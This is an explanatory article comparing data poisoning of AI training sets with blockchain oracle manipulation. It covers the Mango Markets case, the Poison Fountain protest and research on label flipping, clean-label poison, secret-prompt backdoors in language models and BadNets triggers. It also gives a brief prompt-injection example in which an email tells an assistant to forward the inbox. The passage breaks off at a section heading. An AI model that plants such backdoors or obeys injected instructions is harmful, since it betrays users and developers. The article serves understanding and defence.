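# Data poisoning and oracle manipulation: false inputs to AI training and to blockchains

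## Training data, blockchains and facts that software cannot check

Data poisoning and oracle manipulation are attacks on software through its inputs. In data poisoning, an attacker plants corrupted examples in the data an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from. In oracle manipulation, an attacker gets a false or manufactured value into an oracle, a service that supplies blockchain programs with outside facts such as prices or temperatures. The attacker does not need to break into the model or the program, because both can run as designed and still do harm when their input is bad.

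AI training systems and blockchains have little in common technically, and mostly different people study them. Their shared weakness is that neither can independently compare data with the world it describes.

### How a language model gets its data

A large language model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, starts as a network of numbers, called parameters, set at random. Developers run text through the network and adjust the parameters in stages. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook for a course at Leiden University, gives the usual order: acquire data, pretrain, fine-tune, then tune to human preferences.

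Most of the text comes from the web. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of billions of pages, is a standard starting point, and AI companies also run their own crawlers, programs that visit sites and copy their content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists Common Crawl and the company's crawler GPTBot, whose material runs from about March 2013 to May 2026. It also lists data from partner companies, users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT (subject to their settings), examples that professionals wrote for training, and synthetic data, meaning data that other AI models generated. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the model Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, platforms where anyone can upload data.

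Each company says the text contains more than 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If four tokens equal three words, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need more than 50,000 years to read it.

So programs check the data. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes one such pipeline, for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens. The pipeline strips menus and boilerplate from each page, blocks addresses on known malicious domains, keeps only text that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese, screens for prohibited content, removes near-duplicates, and finally applies two AI models that assess quality. None of these steps tests whether a page's claims are true.

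Filters also work best against what their makers can specify in advance. To keep test questions out of the training data for a small model meant for phones and similar devices, *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) deleted the 2.3 million documents that shared a 13-word run with a test item. This was possible because the test questions were known, whereas defenders have no list of the documents that an attacker planted. The paper also found that 11.6 percent of its tokens were duplicates, mostly because three well-known datasets all derive from Common Crawl, so datasets with different names may not be independent sources.

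Some developers may come to filter training data less. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), models with more than 330 million parameters eventually did better when trained on raw Common Crawl text than on any of five filtered versions. But the experiments used at most 10 billion tokens and measured the effect of ordinary web clutter, not of text written to corrupt a model.

**Pretraining** comes next. The model predicts each token from those before it, and training raises the quantity

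L(U) = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

U is the text, uᵢ is its i-th token, k is the number of earlier tokens the model works from, Θ stands for the parameters, and P is the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sentence in the data shifts Θ to make that sentence more probable, just as a true one would.

**Fine-tuning** makes this text predictor useful by training it further on a much smaller set of examples of the behaviour developers want, such as questions with good answers. This typically takes minutes to hours, while pretraining a large commercial model may take months. Preference tuning follows. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, and developers train a second model to predict which ones people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers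 that the second model scores highly. Increasingly, another AI model makes the comparisons instead of people.

Training can also continue after release, using data from anyone who uses the product. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company, which makes a coding assistant, retrains its model Composer on users' work and produces a new version every five hours.

In **federated learning**, the training data never reach the developer. A server sends the current model to many devices, such as phones. Each device trains the model briefly on its own data and returns only the resulting change in the parameters. The server then averages the changes. If device i holds nᵢ of the n examples and returns the change Δᵢ, the new model is the old one plus Σᵢ (nᵢ/n)Δᵢ, and the next round begins. Users' messages stay on their phones, which is good for privacy, but the server's operator therefore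 cannot inspect the examples or check the nᵢ that each device reports.

### Blockchains, smart contracts and the oracle problem

A blockchain is a record of transactions kept in identical copies on many computers, called nodes. The nodes add a new block of transactions only when they agree on it, so no single owner can rewrite the record. Bitcoin mainly records payments. Ethereum and many later blockchains also run smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move assets by fixed rules. Every node runs the same program on the same input and must get the same result.

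This requirement prevents a smart contract from fetching data from a website, as ordinary software does. If a contract fetched the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, a node in Oslo and a node in Seoul would request it moments apart, and they might get different prices and then disagree about what the contract had done. Contracts can therefore use only data that is already on the chain, as *Distributed Download from an External Data Source in Asynchronous Faulty Settings* (2025) explains, so an oracle has to put the price there first.

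The nodes can then agree on what the oracle reported, but they cannot check whether the report was correct. This is the **oracle problem**: a blockchain is built so that its users don't have to trust anybody, yet they must trust whoever supplies its facts. Caldarelli (2025), in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?*, distinguishes integrity from truth. A blockchain can guarantee that nobody altered a value after it arrived, but not that the value was correct on arrival.

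*SoK: Oracles from the Ground Truth to Market Manipulation* (2021), a survey of 17 oracle systems, gives practical reasons not to have the oracle run the whole service, even though users already trust it. A respected institution is more willing to publish a number than to operate a financial platform, and replacing a bad data source may take less effort than rebuilding everything that depends on it. This separation reduces the trust users need to place in the oracle but does not remove the need for trust.

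A **lending protocol** shows how much can depend on the price an oracle reports. It is a set of smart contracts that takes deposits from some users and lends them to others. There are no credit checks, so borrowers put up collateral worth more than the loan. Suppose a protocol lends up to 75 percent of the collateral's value. A borrower deposits 10 ether when the oracle reports a price of $3,000 per ether, which makes the collateral worth $30,000, and then borrows $20,000. If the debt rises above 80 percent of the collateral's value, anyone may repay it and take collateral at a discount, which is called liquidation. This loan can be liquidated once the reported price falls below $2,500.

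If the oracle reports $2,400 while ether still trades at $3,000, the borrower loses collateral although the loan was sound. If it reports $6,000, the borrower can draw $45,000 against ether worth $30,000 and never repay, and the depositors lose the $15,000 difference. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) builds this into a formal model of credit risk, in which an oracle error leads to a shortfall for depositors.

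A **prediction market** trades contracts whose payout depends on an event, for example one dollar if it happens and nothing if it does not. Traders read a price of 30 cents as roughly a 30 percent chance. Somebody has to declare what happened. On Polymarket, a large market that runs on a blockchain, a participant proposes an answer and posts a bond, a sum of money they can lose if the answer is wrong. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a fixed period. A first dispute can reset the question, and a later one can send it to further adjudication.

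In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, Nechepurenko (2026) counted 159,447 proposals and 1,604 disputes on Polymarket, about one dispute per hundred proposals. This low rate is consistent with nearly all proposals being honest, but also with few people checking them. The questions can also shift. The markets' creators issued 1,549 clarifications of the rules, typically after the request for an answer already existed.

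### From the world to the action

*SoK* splits an oracle's work into modules, from the "ground truth" through data sources and reporters to aggregation and disputes. A shorter, five-step version also fits training data.

| Step | A price for a lending protocol | A web page for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| World | People buy and sell ether | Things happen, and people form views of them |
| Measurement | Exchanges record the trades | Somebody writes a page |
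| Report | Reporters send prices to the blockchain | A crawler copies the page into a dataset |
| Combination | A contract takes the average or the middle value | Developers filter the dataset and mix it with others |
| Action | The protocol lends or liquidates | Training changes the parameters, and the model answers users |

The same temperature reading can end up in both AI training data and a blockchain. According to the broker Interactive Brokers, daily highs in the United States come from automated weather stations, usually at a city's main airport, though New York's station is in Central Park. Kalshi, an American exchange, runs prediction markets on these highs. Its contract terms for New York, *NHIGH*, base the outcome on the maximum in the National Weather Service's daily climate report for Central Park. Kalshi's *Weather Markets* says the final report usually comes out the following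 morning. Suppose a smart contract copied these terms.

One July afternoon, the air temperature in the park peaks at 84°F, but something hot near the thermometer makes it read 87. The next morning's climate report correctly repeats that reading, and an oracle passes it to the blockchain. The oracle has no other readings to combine it with, because the terms name only one station. The contract pays everyone who bet on 86 or more. If the Weather Service later revises the figure to 84, the winners keep their money, because Kalshi's terms disregard revisions made after the market has expired.

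The same 87 also goes into an archive used to train a forecasting model. The archive holds readings from many stations over many years, so this one changes the model's parameters only minutely. Correcting the archive before the next training run would remove the error entirely. Otherwise the error stays, and nobody can trace a later forecast back to it. One wrong afternoon has little effect on the model, but a station that reads three degrees high all summer might matter, at least for forecasts of Manhattan.

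Even when the thermometer works, New York may have more than one reported high for a given day. Brown (2026), in *Nuances in the Calculations of Daily Temperature Market Values*, warns traders that the Weather Service's online time series, its official daily report and the hourly reports from airport stations can show different highs for the same day. An oracle that reads the wrong source reports an accurate figure, but not the one the contract specifies.

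The two systems differ most in timing. Once a blockchain confirms a transaction, nobody can undo it. Monperrus (2025) notes in *Software Supply Chain Security of Web3* that one vulnerability can cost hundreds of millions of dollars within seconds. Polymarket's dispute period allows some time for checking. A lending protocol has less time, because liquidation protects depositors only while the price is current.

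False training data causes harm only after a delay. GPTBot's crawl for GPT-6 Astra ended in May 2026 and the model reached the European market on 3 September, so European customers could not see any effect of a page collected in the last days of the crawl until about three months later. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that the delay can be far shorter.

Oracle data is also easier to inspect than training data. An oracle posts its values on a public record, where anyone can later compare them with other sources. The leading AI companies publish only summaries of their training sets, by category. A developer also cannot simply delete one example from a finished model, because its influence is spread across all the parameters. The sure remedy is to retrain the model without it.

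### Where the two fields began

Research on poisoned training data came out of computer security. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (Oseni, Moustafa and colleagues, 2020) cites work by Barreno and colleagues, who showed how an attacker with knowledge of a model could shift the distribution of its training data. By 2020 the wider field of attacks on machine learning had grown enough that Oseni and colleagues found 16 surveys from 2018 to 2020 alone.

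*Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles* (Caldarelli, 2023) traces blockchain oracles to a more exact date, 25 July 2011, when the Bitcoin developer Mike Hearn added the idea to a wiki page. In Hearn's example, a grandson can collect his inheritance only after a trusted server confirms his grandfather's death by signing the transaction. Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, had already objected that outside data might differ between nodes and split the chain, and another early developer, Gavin Andresen, called the use of such data "cheating". *Two thousand years of the oracle problem* (Caldarelli and Ornaghi, 2025) follows the word "oracle" back to Alan Turing, who in 1939 imagined a computing machine with access to a black box that answers questions, and from there to Delphi. Hearn remembered taking the word from cryptography. Academic papers on blockchain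 oracles appeared only from 2017 or 2018, by which time most development had moved from Bitcoin to Ethereum and other chains.

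## What data poisoning and oracle manipulation are

Both definitions include intent. A data poisoner adds or alters training data to make the resulting model behave as the poisoner wants, and an oracle manipulator gets an oracle to deliver a value that benefits the manipulator.

Neither definition requires a false statement. Suppose a hotel owner uploads ten thousand genuine complaints about a rival hotel to a public dataset and leaves out the praise. A model trained on the dataset will probably describe the rival unfavorably. Many false statements on the web are not poisoning, because nobody wrote them to influence a model.

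There are two ways to manipulate an oracle. **Source manipulation** changes the thing being measured, so that an accurate report carries a manufactured value. **Report falsification** delivers a value that differs from the measured one. The thermometer in Central Park read 87°F on an afternoon when the air peaked at 84. If a bettor put the hot object beside it, this was source manipulation, because the air touching the sensor really was 87 degrees and every later report of it was accurate. If the thermometer had read 84 and the oracle's operator had sent 87, that would have been report falsification.

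Anyone can catch the falsified report by comparing it with the Weather Service's record. That comparison would not reveal the heated thermometer, because the record also contains the 87, so detecting the heating would require another thermometer or a witness.

### Attacks that resemble them

Two short formulas help to separate data poisoning from other attacks on AI models:

Θ = T(D)

y = f(x; Θ)

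D is the training data, T the training procedure and Θ, as before, the parameters. Once the model is in use, x is the input, f the computation the model performs, and y the output. Poisoning changes D, and training on the changed data then changes Θ, which can affect anyone who later uses the model.

An **adversarial input** changes only x. A few altered pixels can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, but the model stays the same, so other users' images are unaffected. In 2020, Oseni and colleagues called this evasion and described it as the most prevalent type of attack on machine learning models. A backdoor requires the attacker to change D before training and someone to later supply an x that contains the trigger.

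**Prompt injection** also works through x. The attacker hides instructions in text that a language model will read during a task, such as a line in an email telling an AI assistant to forward the rest of the inbox. The assistant receives the user's instructions and the email as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instructions.

An attacker can also corrupt a store of text that the model uses. Many assistants search the web or a company's files and add what they find to x before answering. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, may save notes and use them in later sessions. Text planted in any of these sources changes the model's input without changing what it has learned.

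People easily confuse poisoned training data with false pages that a chatbot finds through live search. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked tech reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. The page put the journalist first and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. Despite Schneier's title, this was probably not poisoned training data. Models are usually released months after their training data is crawled, so the chatbots had most likely found the page through live search. In that case, deleting the page would soon end the false answers. But if a crawler had already copied the page into a training dataset, a later model might repeat the ranking even after the page was deleted.

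**Weight tampering** changes Θ directly. Someone with access to the parameter file edits or replaces it. Users can detect this by comparing the file's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the developer published. Fingerprints don't help against poisoning, because the developer produced the poisoned file and the fingerprints match.

Accidental errors can do as much harm as attacks. A badly placed weather station distorts a forecasting model just as a deliberately heated one would, and a misplaced decimal point can ruin a price feed. It may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether an error was deliberate. The difference still matters for defence because an attacker, unlike an accidental error, can study the filters engineers install and adapt to them.

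The word "oracle" also causes confusion because it has another meaning in machine learning. There, an "oracle attack" can mean sending a model many queries and studying its answers in order to copy the model or find inputs that fool it. The model is the oracle, in Turing's sense of a black box that answers questions. The attacker extracts information from the model rather than feeding it false data, and no blockchain is involved.

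### What the attacker can touch, know, want and spend

A **threat model** describes the attacker that security researchers are defending against, including what that attacker can access. A defence that works against an outsider who can only publish a website may fail against an employee who can log in to the system.

Most poisoners can control only a small part of the training data. They can publish web pages, upload datasets, rate a chatbot's answers or, in federated learning, run some of the devices. They usually cannot delete other people's data or change how the developer trains the model. An employee of the developer or of a company that labels its data can do more. Oseni and colleagues note that an attacker may alter either the examples or just their labels, for instance by marking fraudulent bank transfers as genuine in a fraud detector's training data.

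Anyone with enough money can move the prices an oracle reads by trading on the exchange that supplies them. Falsifying the oracle's report requires control of part of the reporting system, such as the reporter's computer or the private key, a secret number the reporter uses to sign its messages.

Attackers on blockchains tend to know their target far better than data poisoners do. The code of most large smart contracts is public, so an attacker can read which oracle a lending protocol uses and how much it lends against each asset, and can calculate the result of an attack in advance. A poisoner seldom knows which pages will pass a developer's filters or what else the dataset will contain.

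A company that poisons a model to make it recommend the company's products is attacking what Oseni and colleagues call the model's integrity, because the model still works except where the attacker chose to make it fail. Other poisoners want to make a model useless to everybody. Oracle attackers usually just want money, for example from a loan against overpriced collateral.

The two attacks also differ in cost. Web pages are cheap to publish, so a poisoner's budget depends mainly on how many documents the attack needs. Moving the price that an oracle reports takes capital. An attacker without capital can sometimes use a flash loan, a loan without collateral that the borrower must repay within the same blockchain transaction.

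### When an attack pays

An attacker who wants money has a reason to attack when the expected gain exceeds the cost of corruption plus the expected penalty:

p·G > C + q·F

G is the payout, p is how much the attack raises the chance of getting it, C is the cost of the attack, q is the chance of punishment and F is the size of the punishment in money.

Suppose a bettor holds contracts that pay $20,000 if New York's recorded high reaches 86 degrees. The chance of that is 10 percent, and heating the thermometer would raise it to 80 percent. Cheating therefore raises the expected payout by 70 percent of $20,000, or $14,000. If the tampering costs $500 and carries a 5 percent risk of a $100,000 penalty, its expected cost is $5,500, so cheating is profitable on average. A 15 percent risk would raise the expected cost to $15,500, more than the bettor expects to gain.

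A bet ten times as large would make the manipulation profitable again, because the expected gain would rise to $140,000 while the cost of heating a thermometer would stay the same. An oracle's safety therefore depends on everything that anyone has staked on its value, including bets on other platforms that its operator may not know about. Blockchain designers aim for **economic security**, which means that corrupting a system costs an attacker more than they can earn by doing it. This comparison leaves out the penalty, a prudent choice when the attacker may be anonymous.

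The inequality works poorly when attackers want disruption rather than money. Counting the satisfaction of doing damage as part of G would make the inequality hold for every attack that anyone carried out, so it would predict nothing. A defender also cannot look up how much a protester or a hostile government would spend to see a system fail. Even a financial motive can be hard to see, because someone who has bet against a protocol's token may profit from wrecking the protocol even if the attack itself loses money.

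### Mango Markets: a real price and a disputed fraud

Mango Markets was a trading and lending platform that ran on smart contracts. In October 2022 the trader Avraham Eisenberg took about $110 million from it without breaking into anything.

The platform had its own token, MNGO, and offered perpetuals, which are contracts with no expiry date that gain or lose value with a token's price. Eisenberg used two accounts to trade MNGO perpetuals with himself, so that one account would gain if the token rose. He then drove up the token's price on other exchanges, from $0.04 to a peak of $0.91 according to Blockworks' *Mango Markets Wants Eisenberg To Pay Up*. The account that had bought the perpetuals now showed a large profit, which Mango's smart contracts accepted as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed other users' deposits against it.

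This was source manipulation. The price was real in the sense that MNGO did trade at it, and the oracle did not misreport it.

Holders of MNGO governed the platform by vote, as a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). They agreed to a settlement under which Eisenberg returned $67 million and kept $47 million as a "bug bounty", the kind of reward companies pay for reports of security flaws. They also promised not to pursue criminal investigations. The law firm McMillan points out that Eisenberg voted for the settlement with tokens acquired in the exploit.

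The vote did not bind prosecutors. In 2024 a jury in New York convicted Eisenberg of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. In May 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned all three verdicts. He acquitted Eisenberg only of wire fraud. He threw out the commodities convictions because the alleged crime had no significant ties to New York, according to Coinspeaker's *Mango Markets Hacker Avraham Eisenberg’s Fraud Charges Dismissed*, so that ruling did not settle whether Eisenberg manipulated the market.

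The dispute over wire fraud is about whether Eisenberg deceived anybody. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* reports that Judge Subramanian found that Mango had no terms of service and never required users to promise repayment. Eisenberg pressed a button labelled "borrow", but the judge thought it could equally have read "access collateral". The judge also found that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because the platform measured its value automatically.

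Prosecutors answer that "borrow" plainly implies an intention to repay, and they point to instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid. They also reject the idea that nobody can defraud a program. They argue that banks use software to approve loans too, and that the people who controlled Mango's software could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

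The user guide weakens the claim that "borrow" carried no obligation. But lending protocols require collateral because some borrowers won't repay, so a failure to repay is weak evidence of deceit. The collateral is the harder problem for prosecutors, because Eisenberg didn't need to misstate its value. The oracle accurately reported the price he had manipulated. Fraud generally requires deception, and source manipulation can succeed without a false statement to the victim. The law against market manipulation seems to fit better, because it covers the trades themselves.

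The ruling on those trades gives less support to the view that "code is law", meaning that whatever a smart contract permits is allowed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) notes that the court considered the platform's design when deciding what its users could expect of one another, but judged trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market.

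Eisenberg called the operation a "successful and legal trading strategy", which suggests that he thought the expected penalty, q·F, was close to zero. An attacker acts on his own estimate of that penalty, but Eisenberg was still arrested and faced years of litigation.

Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal, filing their arguments on 22 December 2025, and the appeal was pending in January 2026. Eisenberg was then serving a four-year prison sentence, but for an unrelated offence. The civil cases have also dragged on:

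- The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, two US regulators, each sued him, and Coinspeaker reported both suits still open after the May 2025 ruling. The Justice Department asked for a pause in the commodities regulator's suit until the criminal case ends, according to MLex's *US seeks stay in CFTC case against crypto investor Avraham Eisenberg*.
- Mango sued him for the money he had kept. His lawyers say that the 2022 vote settled the matter.
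- Eisenberg has brought a contract suit of his own in Wyoming against Mango Labs, a company behind the platform, as Law360's *Eisenberg v. Mango Labs LLC et al* (2026) records.

The DAO voted to shut down in January 2025, according to DL News' *Mango Markets*, an index of the outlet's coverage.

### Where Chainlink draws the line

Whether Mango's loss was also an oracle failure depends on whose definition is used. Chainlink supplies price feeds, which are oracles that report asset prices. Its *Market Manipulation vs. Oracle Exploits* uses the example of an asset that would trade at $100 without interference. If a manipulator pushes the market price to $200 and the oracle reports $200, Chainlink calls this market manipulation, since the oracle reported the market price correctly. If the market price stays at $100 but the oracle reports $70, Chainlink calls it an oracle exploit.

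That is close to the difference between source manipulation and report falsification, but the two distinctions differ when an oracle reads only some of the exchanges. In another of Chainlink's examples, an asset trades on five exchanges, two of which handle 85 percent of the volume. The oracle reads only the other three, and an attacker moves the price on those. Chainlink counts this as an oracle exploit because the reported price differs from that of the market as a whole. It is still source manipulation because the oracle correctly reported the prices it measured. Chainlink's term also covers negligent reports, which are honest errors rather than manipulation.

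Chainlink has a commercial interest in this definition. The first step it recommends to developers is to use its own price feeds. Under the definition, a feed is not at fault when the whole market moves, but a competitor's feed is at fault when it covers too few exchanges.

The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. A price feed that covers more exchanges helps against an attack on three small ones, but even an accurate feed can't protect a lender once the price has moved everywhere. For that case, Chainlink advises developers to examine an asset's market before deciding how much to lend against it. Mango's case could fit either of Chainlink's categories, depending on how much of MNGO's trading took place on the exchanges that the oracle read.

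### Poison Fountain: poisoning as protest

Poison Fountain, a project that started in early January 2026, invites website owners to feed bad data to AI crawlers. Landymore (2026) explains in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the project supplies links to a practically endless stream of poisoned computer code, which contains logic errors and other bugs. Owners hide the links in their pages, where crawlers follow them but human visitors do not notice them. A model that learns from enough of this code should write worse code.

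The organisers' stated reason is fear of AI. On their website, they endorse the view of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An insider told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the members work for major US AI companies. The insider argued that "what's left is weapons" because regulation can no longer stop a technology that has already spread around the world.

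Some supporters object to how crawlers treat websites. According to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026), the Reddit community r/PoisonFountain is retaliating against crawlers that overload small websites and ignore robots.txt, an unenforced file that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. The community aimed to serve one terabyte of poisoned data a day by the end of 2026.

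That is roughly 250 billion tokens, so 40 days' supply would match the 10 trillion tokens of a large training set. But the goal is for what websites serve, and developers don't keep all of it. They remove near-duplicates and can run code to see whether it works. The stream is also public, so an AI company can download it and train a filter to recognise similar data. Landymore doubted whether many sites would take part and whether the poison would get past the companies. If it does, it may mostly harm developers with weak filters and people who use the faulty code, rather than the largest AI companies.

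Users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, disagreed about what the project could achieve. In the discussion *Poison Fountain*, one saw no way that the leading AI companies would give up. Another replied that even a temporary decline in AI would allow time for "a real action", which assumes the poison would work at least for a while. A third took the project for a kind of copy protection that gives good data to companies that pay and poison to those that take data without paying. As another user pointed out, the organisers' statement presents AI itself as the threat, not unpaid use of data.

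Poison Fountain fits the definition of data poisoning because its participants deliberately add training data to make the resulting model perform badly. They might argue that a site owner doesn't owe accurate data to an uninvited crawler, which bears on whether they are to blame but not on what happens to the model. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, has a similar tool that leads crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages, but its purpose is to waste their time. If some of those pages end up in a dataset, that isn't poisoning because it is only a side effect.

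### The two attacks compared

| | Data poisoning | Oracle manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The examples a model learns from | The thing an oracle measures, or the report of it |
| Access it takes | Often just a website or an upload | Money to move a market, or control of a sensor or reporter |
| Knowledge of the target | Usually little | Often the full code |
| Usual aim | A chosen behaviour, or general damage | A payout |
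| When the attacker sees the result | Often after months, if at all | Within seconds or days |
| Hard case | Poison Fountain, a protest on the participants' own websites | Mango Markets, where the oracle reported a real price |

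## How poisoned training data works and how it gets in

People who poison training data usually have one of three aims. In an untargeted, or indiscriminate, attack, the attacker wants to lower a model's overall accuracy, as the organisers of Poison Fountain do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one chosen error. For example, a burglar might want a building's face recognition system to mistake him for an employee but work normally for everybody else. In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants behaviour that appears whenever the input contains a trigger, and can then cause an error on demand.

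General damage is the easiest to notice because developers test a model on a validation set, a group of examples they kept out of training, and a broad fall in accuracy shows up there. Poisoning that causes a single wrong answer barely changes the average accuracy, and a backdoor may not change it at all unless the validation set contains the trigger.

*Witches' Brew* (2020), a paper on targeted attacks against image classifiers, compares the tradeoffs of these two quieter aims. A targeted attacker has to choose the input before training but never has to alter it. An attacker with a backdoor must add the trigger to the input later, but can use it on images that did not exist during training.

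### The attacker's choice and the developer's response

*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, treats poisoning in general as a two-level, or bilevel, optimisation problem. The attacker picks the poison, and the developer then trains the best model for the resulting data:

Choose D₁ to maximise A(Θ*)

where Θ* = arg min_Θ Σ ℓ(f(x; Θ), y), summed over every (x, y) in D₀ ∪ D₁

D₀ is the clean data, D₁ is the poison, and ∪ means that the developer trains on both. Each example pairs an input x with a label y, the dataset's answer for x. As before, Θ stands for the parameters and f(x; Θ) is the model's answer. The loss ℓ measures how far that answer is from the label, and Σ adds up the losses. "Arg min" means the parameters that make the total as small as possible, so Θ* is the finished model. A scores the finished model from the attacker's point of view.

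The three aims differ only in A. For general damage, A is the model's loss on ordinary clean examples. For one chosen error, A is high when the model gives the attacker's preferred answer to the chosen input. For a backdoor, A is high when the model gives the attacker's preferred answer to inputs with the trigger and still does well on inputs without it. The model has to do well on those other inputs because a developer would reject a visibly bad model.

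The attacker can judge a candidate poison exactly only by training a model on it, because Θ* depends on D₁. This is manageable for small, older kinds of classifier. For deep neural networks, an exact solution would require tracing each small change in the poison through the entire training run, which *Witches' Brew* calls intractable.

Attackers therefore use shortcuts. *Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching, in which the attacker works out which direction the parameters must move to produce the desired error, then adjusts the poison until ordinary training on it pushes them in roughly that direction. Backdoor attackers can often skip the search and follow a fixed rule, such as pasting a small patch onto training images that carry the label they want, as *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020) explains.

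### A spam filter with twelve emails

Suppose a spam filter counts the suspicious words in each email. Its developer trains it on five genuine emails, with 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 such words, and five spam emails, with 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12. The model has two parameters, a typical count for each class. The loss for an email is the squared difference between its count and the typical count for its class. The average count in each class minimises the total loss, so training sets the parameters to 2 and 10. The filter assigns a new email to the class with the closer typical count, so the boundary is at 6, and an email with 7 suspicious words goes to the spam folder.

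A spammer now adds two emails to the training data, each with 12 suspicious words and labelled genuine. The average for genuine mail rises to (0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 12 + 12) / 7 = 4.86. The boundary moves to (4.86 + 10) / 2 = 7.43, and the email with 7 suspicious words gets through. All ten original emails stay on the correct side of the boundary, so a developer who tests the filter on them sees no change.

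| Emails added, all labelled genuine | Average for genuine mail | Boundary | Lowest count the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 6.00 | 7 |
| Two with 8 suspicious words | 3.71 | 6.86 | 7 |
| Two with 12 | 4.86 | 7.43 | 8 |
| Four with 12 | 6.44 | 8.22 | 9 |
| One with 40 | 8.33 | 9.17 | 10 |

The attacker's choice of examples matters. Two emails with 8 suspicious words would have achieved nothing. Four with 12 would let one of the original spam emails through, which a test would reveal, so they don't suit a spammer who wants to stay hidden. A single email with 40 does the most damage, but a developer who discards extreme values would delete it. Two emails out of twelve is a much larger share than an attacker could expect to plant in a dataset copied from the web.

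### Flipped labels, honest labels and triggers

In **label flipping**, the attacker changes only the labels of examples already in the dataset, rather than adding mislabelled examples as the spammer did. Flipping labels at random is inefficient. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an algorithm by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the flips that most increase a classifier's error.

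*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) showed how much more damage a falsely labelled example does when its input is also well chosen. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, so a few examples near the boundary largely determine where it lies. The researchers used 100 images to train such classifiers to tell handwritten digits apart, for example 7 from 1. They took an image of a 7, labelled it 1, and changed its pixels step by step in whichever direction most increased the classifier's errors on a separate set of 500 images, updating the classifier after each step.

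In the runs that Biggio and colleagues showed, one altered, mislabeled image raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent. The false label alone did much less. The alterations also made the false label less obvious, because they straightened the lower stroke of the 7 until it looked more like a 1. The result describes a worst case, since Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the algorithm and all the training data, an assumption they called generally unrealistic.

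**Clean-label poison** has labels that a human checker would accept. *Witches' Brew* studies this kind of attack. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label one particular photo of a cat as a dog. The attacker makes faint changes to some photos of dogs, chosen so that learning to label them as dogs also makes the model more likely to label the cat as a dog. Somebody who reviews the training set sees dogs labelled as dogs. The attacker doesn't alter the cat photo, which need not be in the training set. *A Roadmap for Big Model* (2022) defines the clean-label targeted attack by its goal of getting one particular test input misclassified.

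Text can be poisoned in a similar way. *Winter Soldier* (2025) planted secret responses to secret prompts in language models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each secret, the researchers used gradient matching to craft 64 passages of 256 tokens and scattered copies through the training data. They then trained a new model from scratch and gave it the secret prompt. Neither the prompt nor the response appeared in the passages, so searching the dataset for either would have found nothing. Dataset owners can also use the method defensively, by planting a secret and later testing whether somebody's model trained on the data.

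Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the classic demonstration of a **trigger-based backdoor** in *BadNets*, playing the part of a dishonest company paid to train a customer's model. They copied some images of handwritten digits, added a few bright pixels to one corner of each copy as the trigger, and labelled each copy as the next digit up. The resulting network misread more than 99 percent of the digits with the trigger as intended. On clean images its average error was 0.48 percent, compared with 0.50 percent for an honestly trained network.

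They then used a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, each about the size of a sticky note, as a trigger on American traffic signs. The networks labelled more than 90 percent of the stop signs that had a trigger as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow sticky note on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

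Average accuracy on clean signs stayed close to normal, between 87.1 and 90.2 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for the unpoisoned network. But with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3 to 76.3 percent. A customer who checked each type of sign separately might have noticed this drop.

Further training did not remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a backdoored network on clean Swedish signs, it scored 74.9 percent on clean images and 61.6 percent on images with the trigger. This matters because many developers download finished models and adapt them. However, the experiments assumed an unusually powerful attacker, a training company that controls the whole process. In the digit experiments, the researchers sometimes changed the training settings to make the attack work, which someone who can only publish a web page could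 not do.

### Web pages that change after somebody lists them

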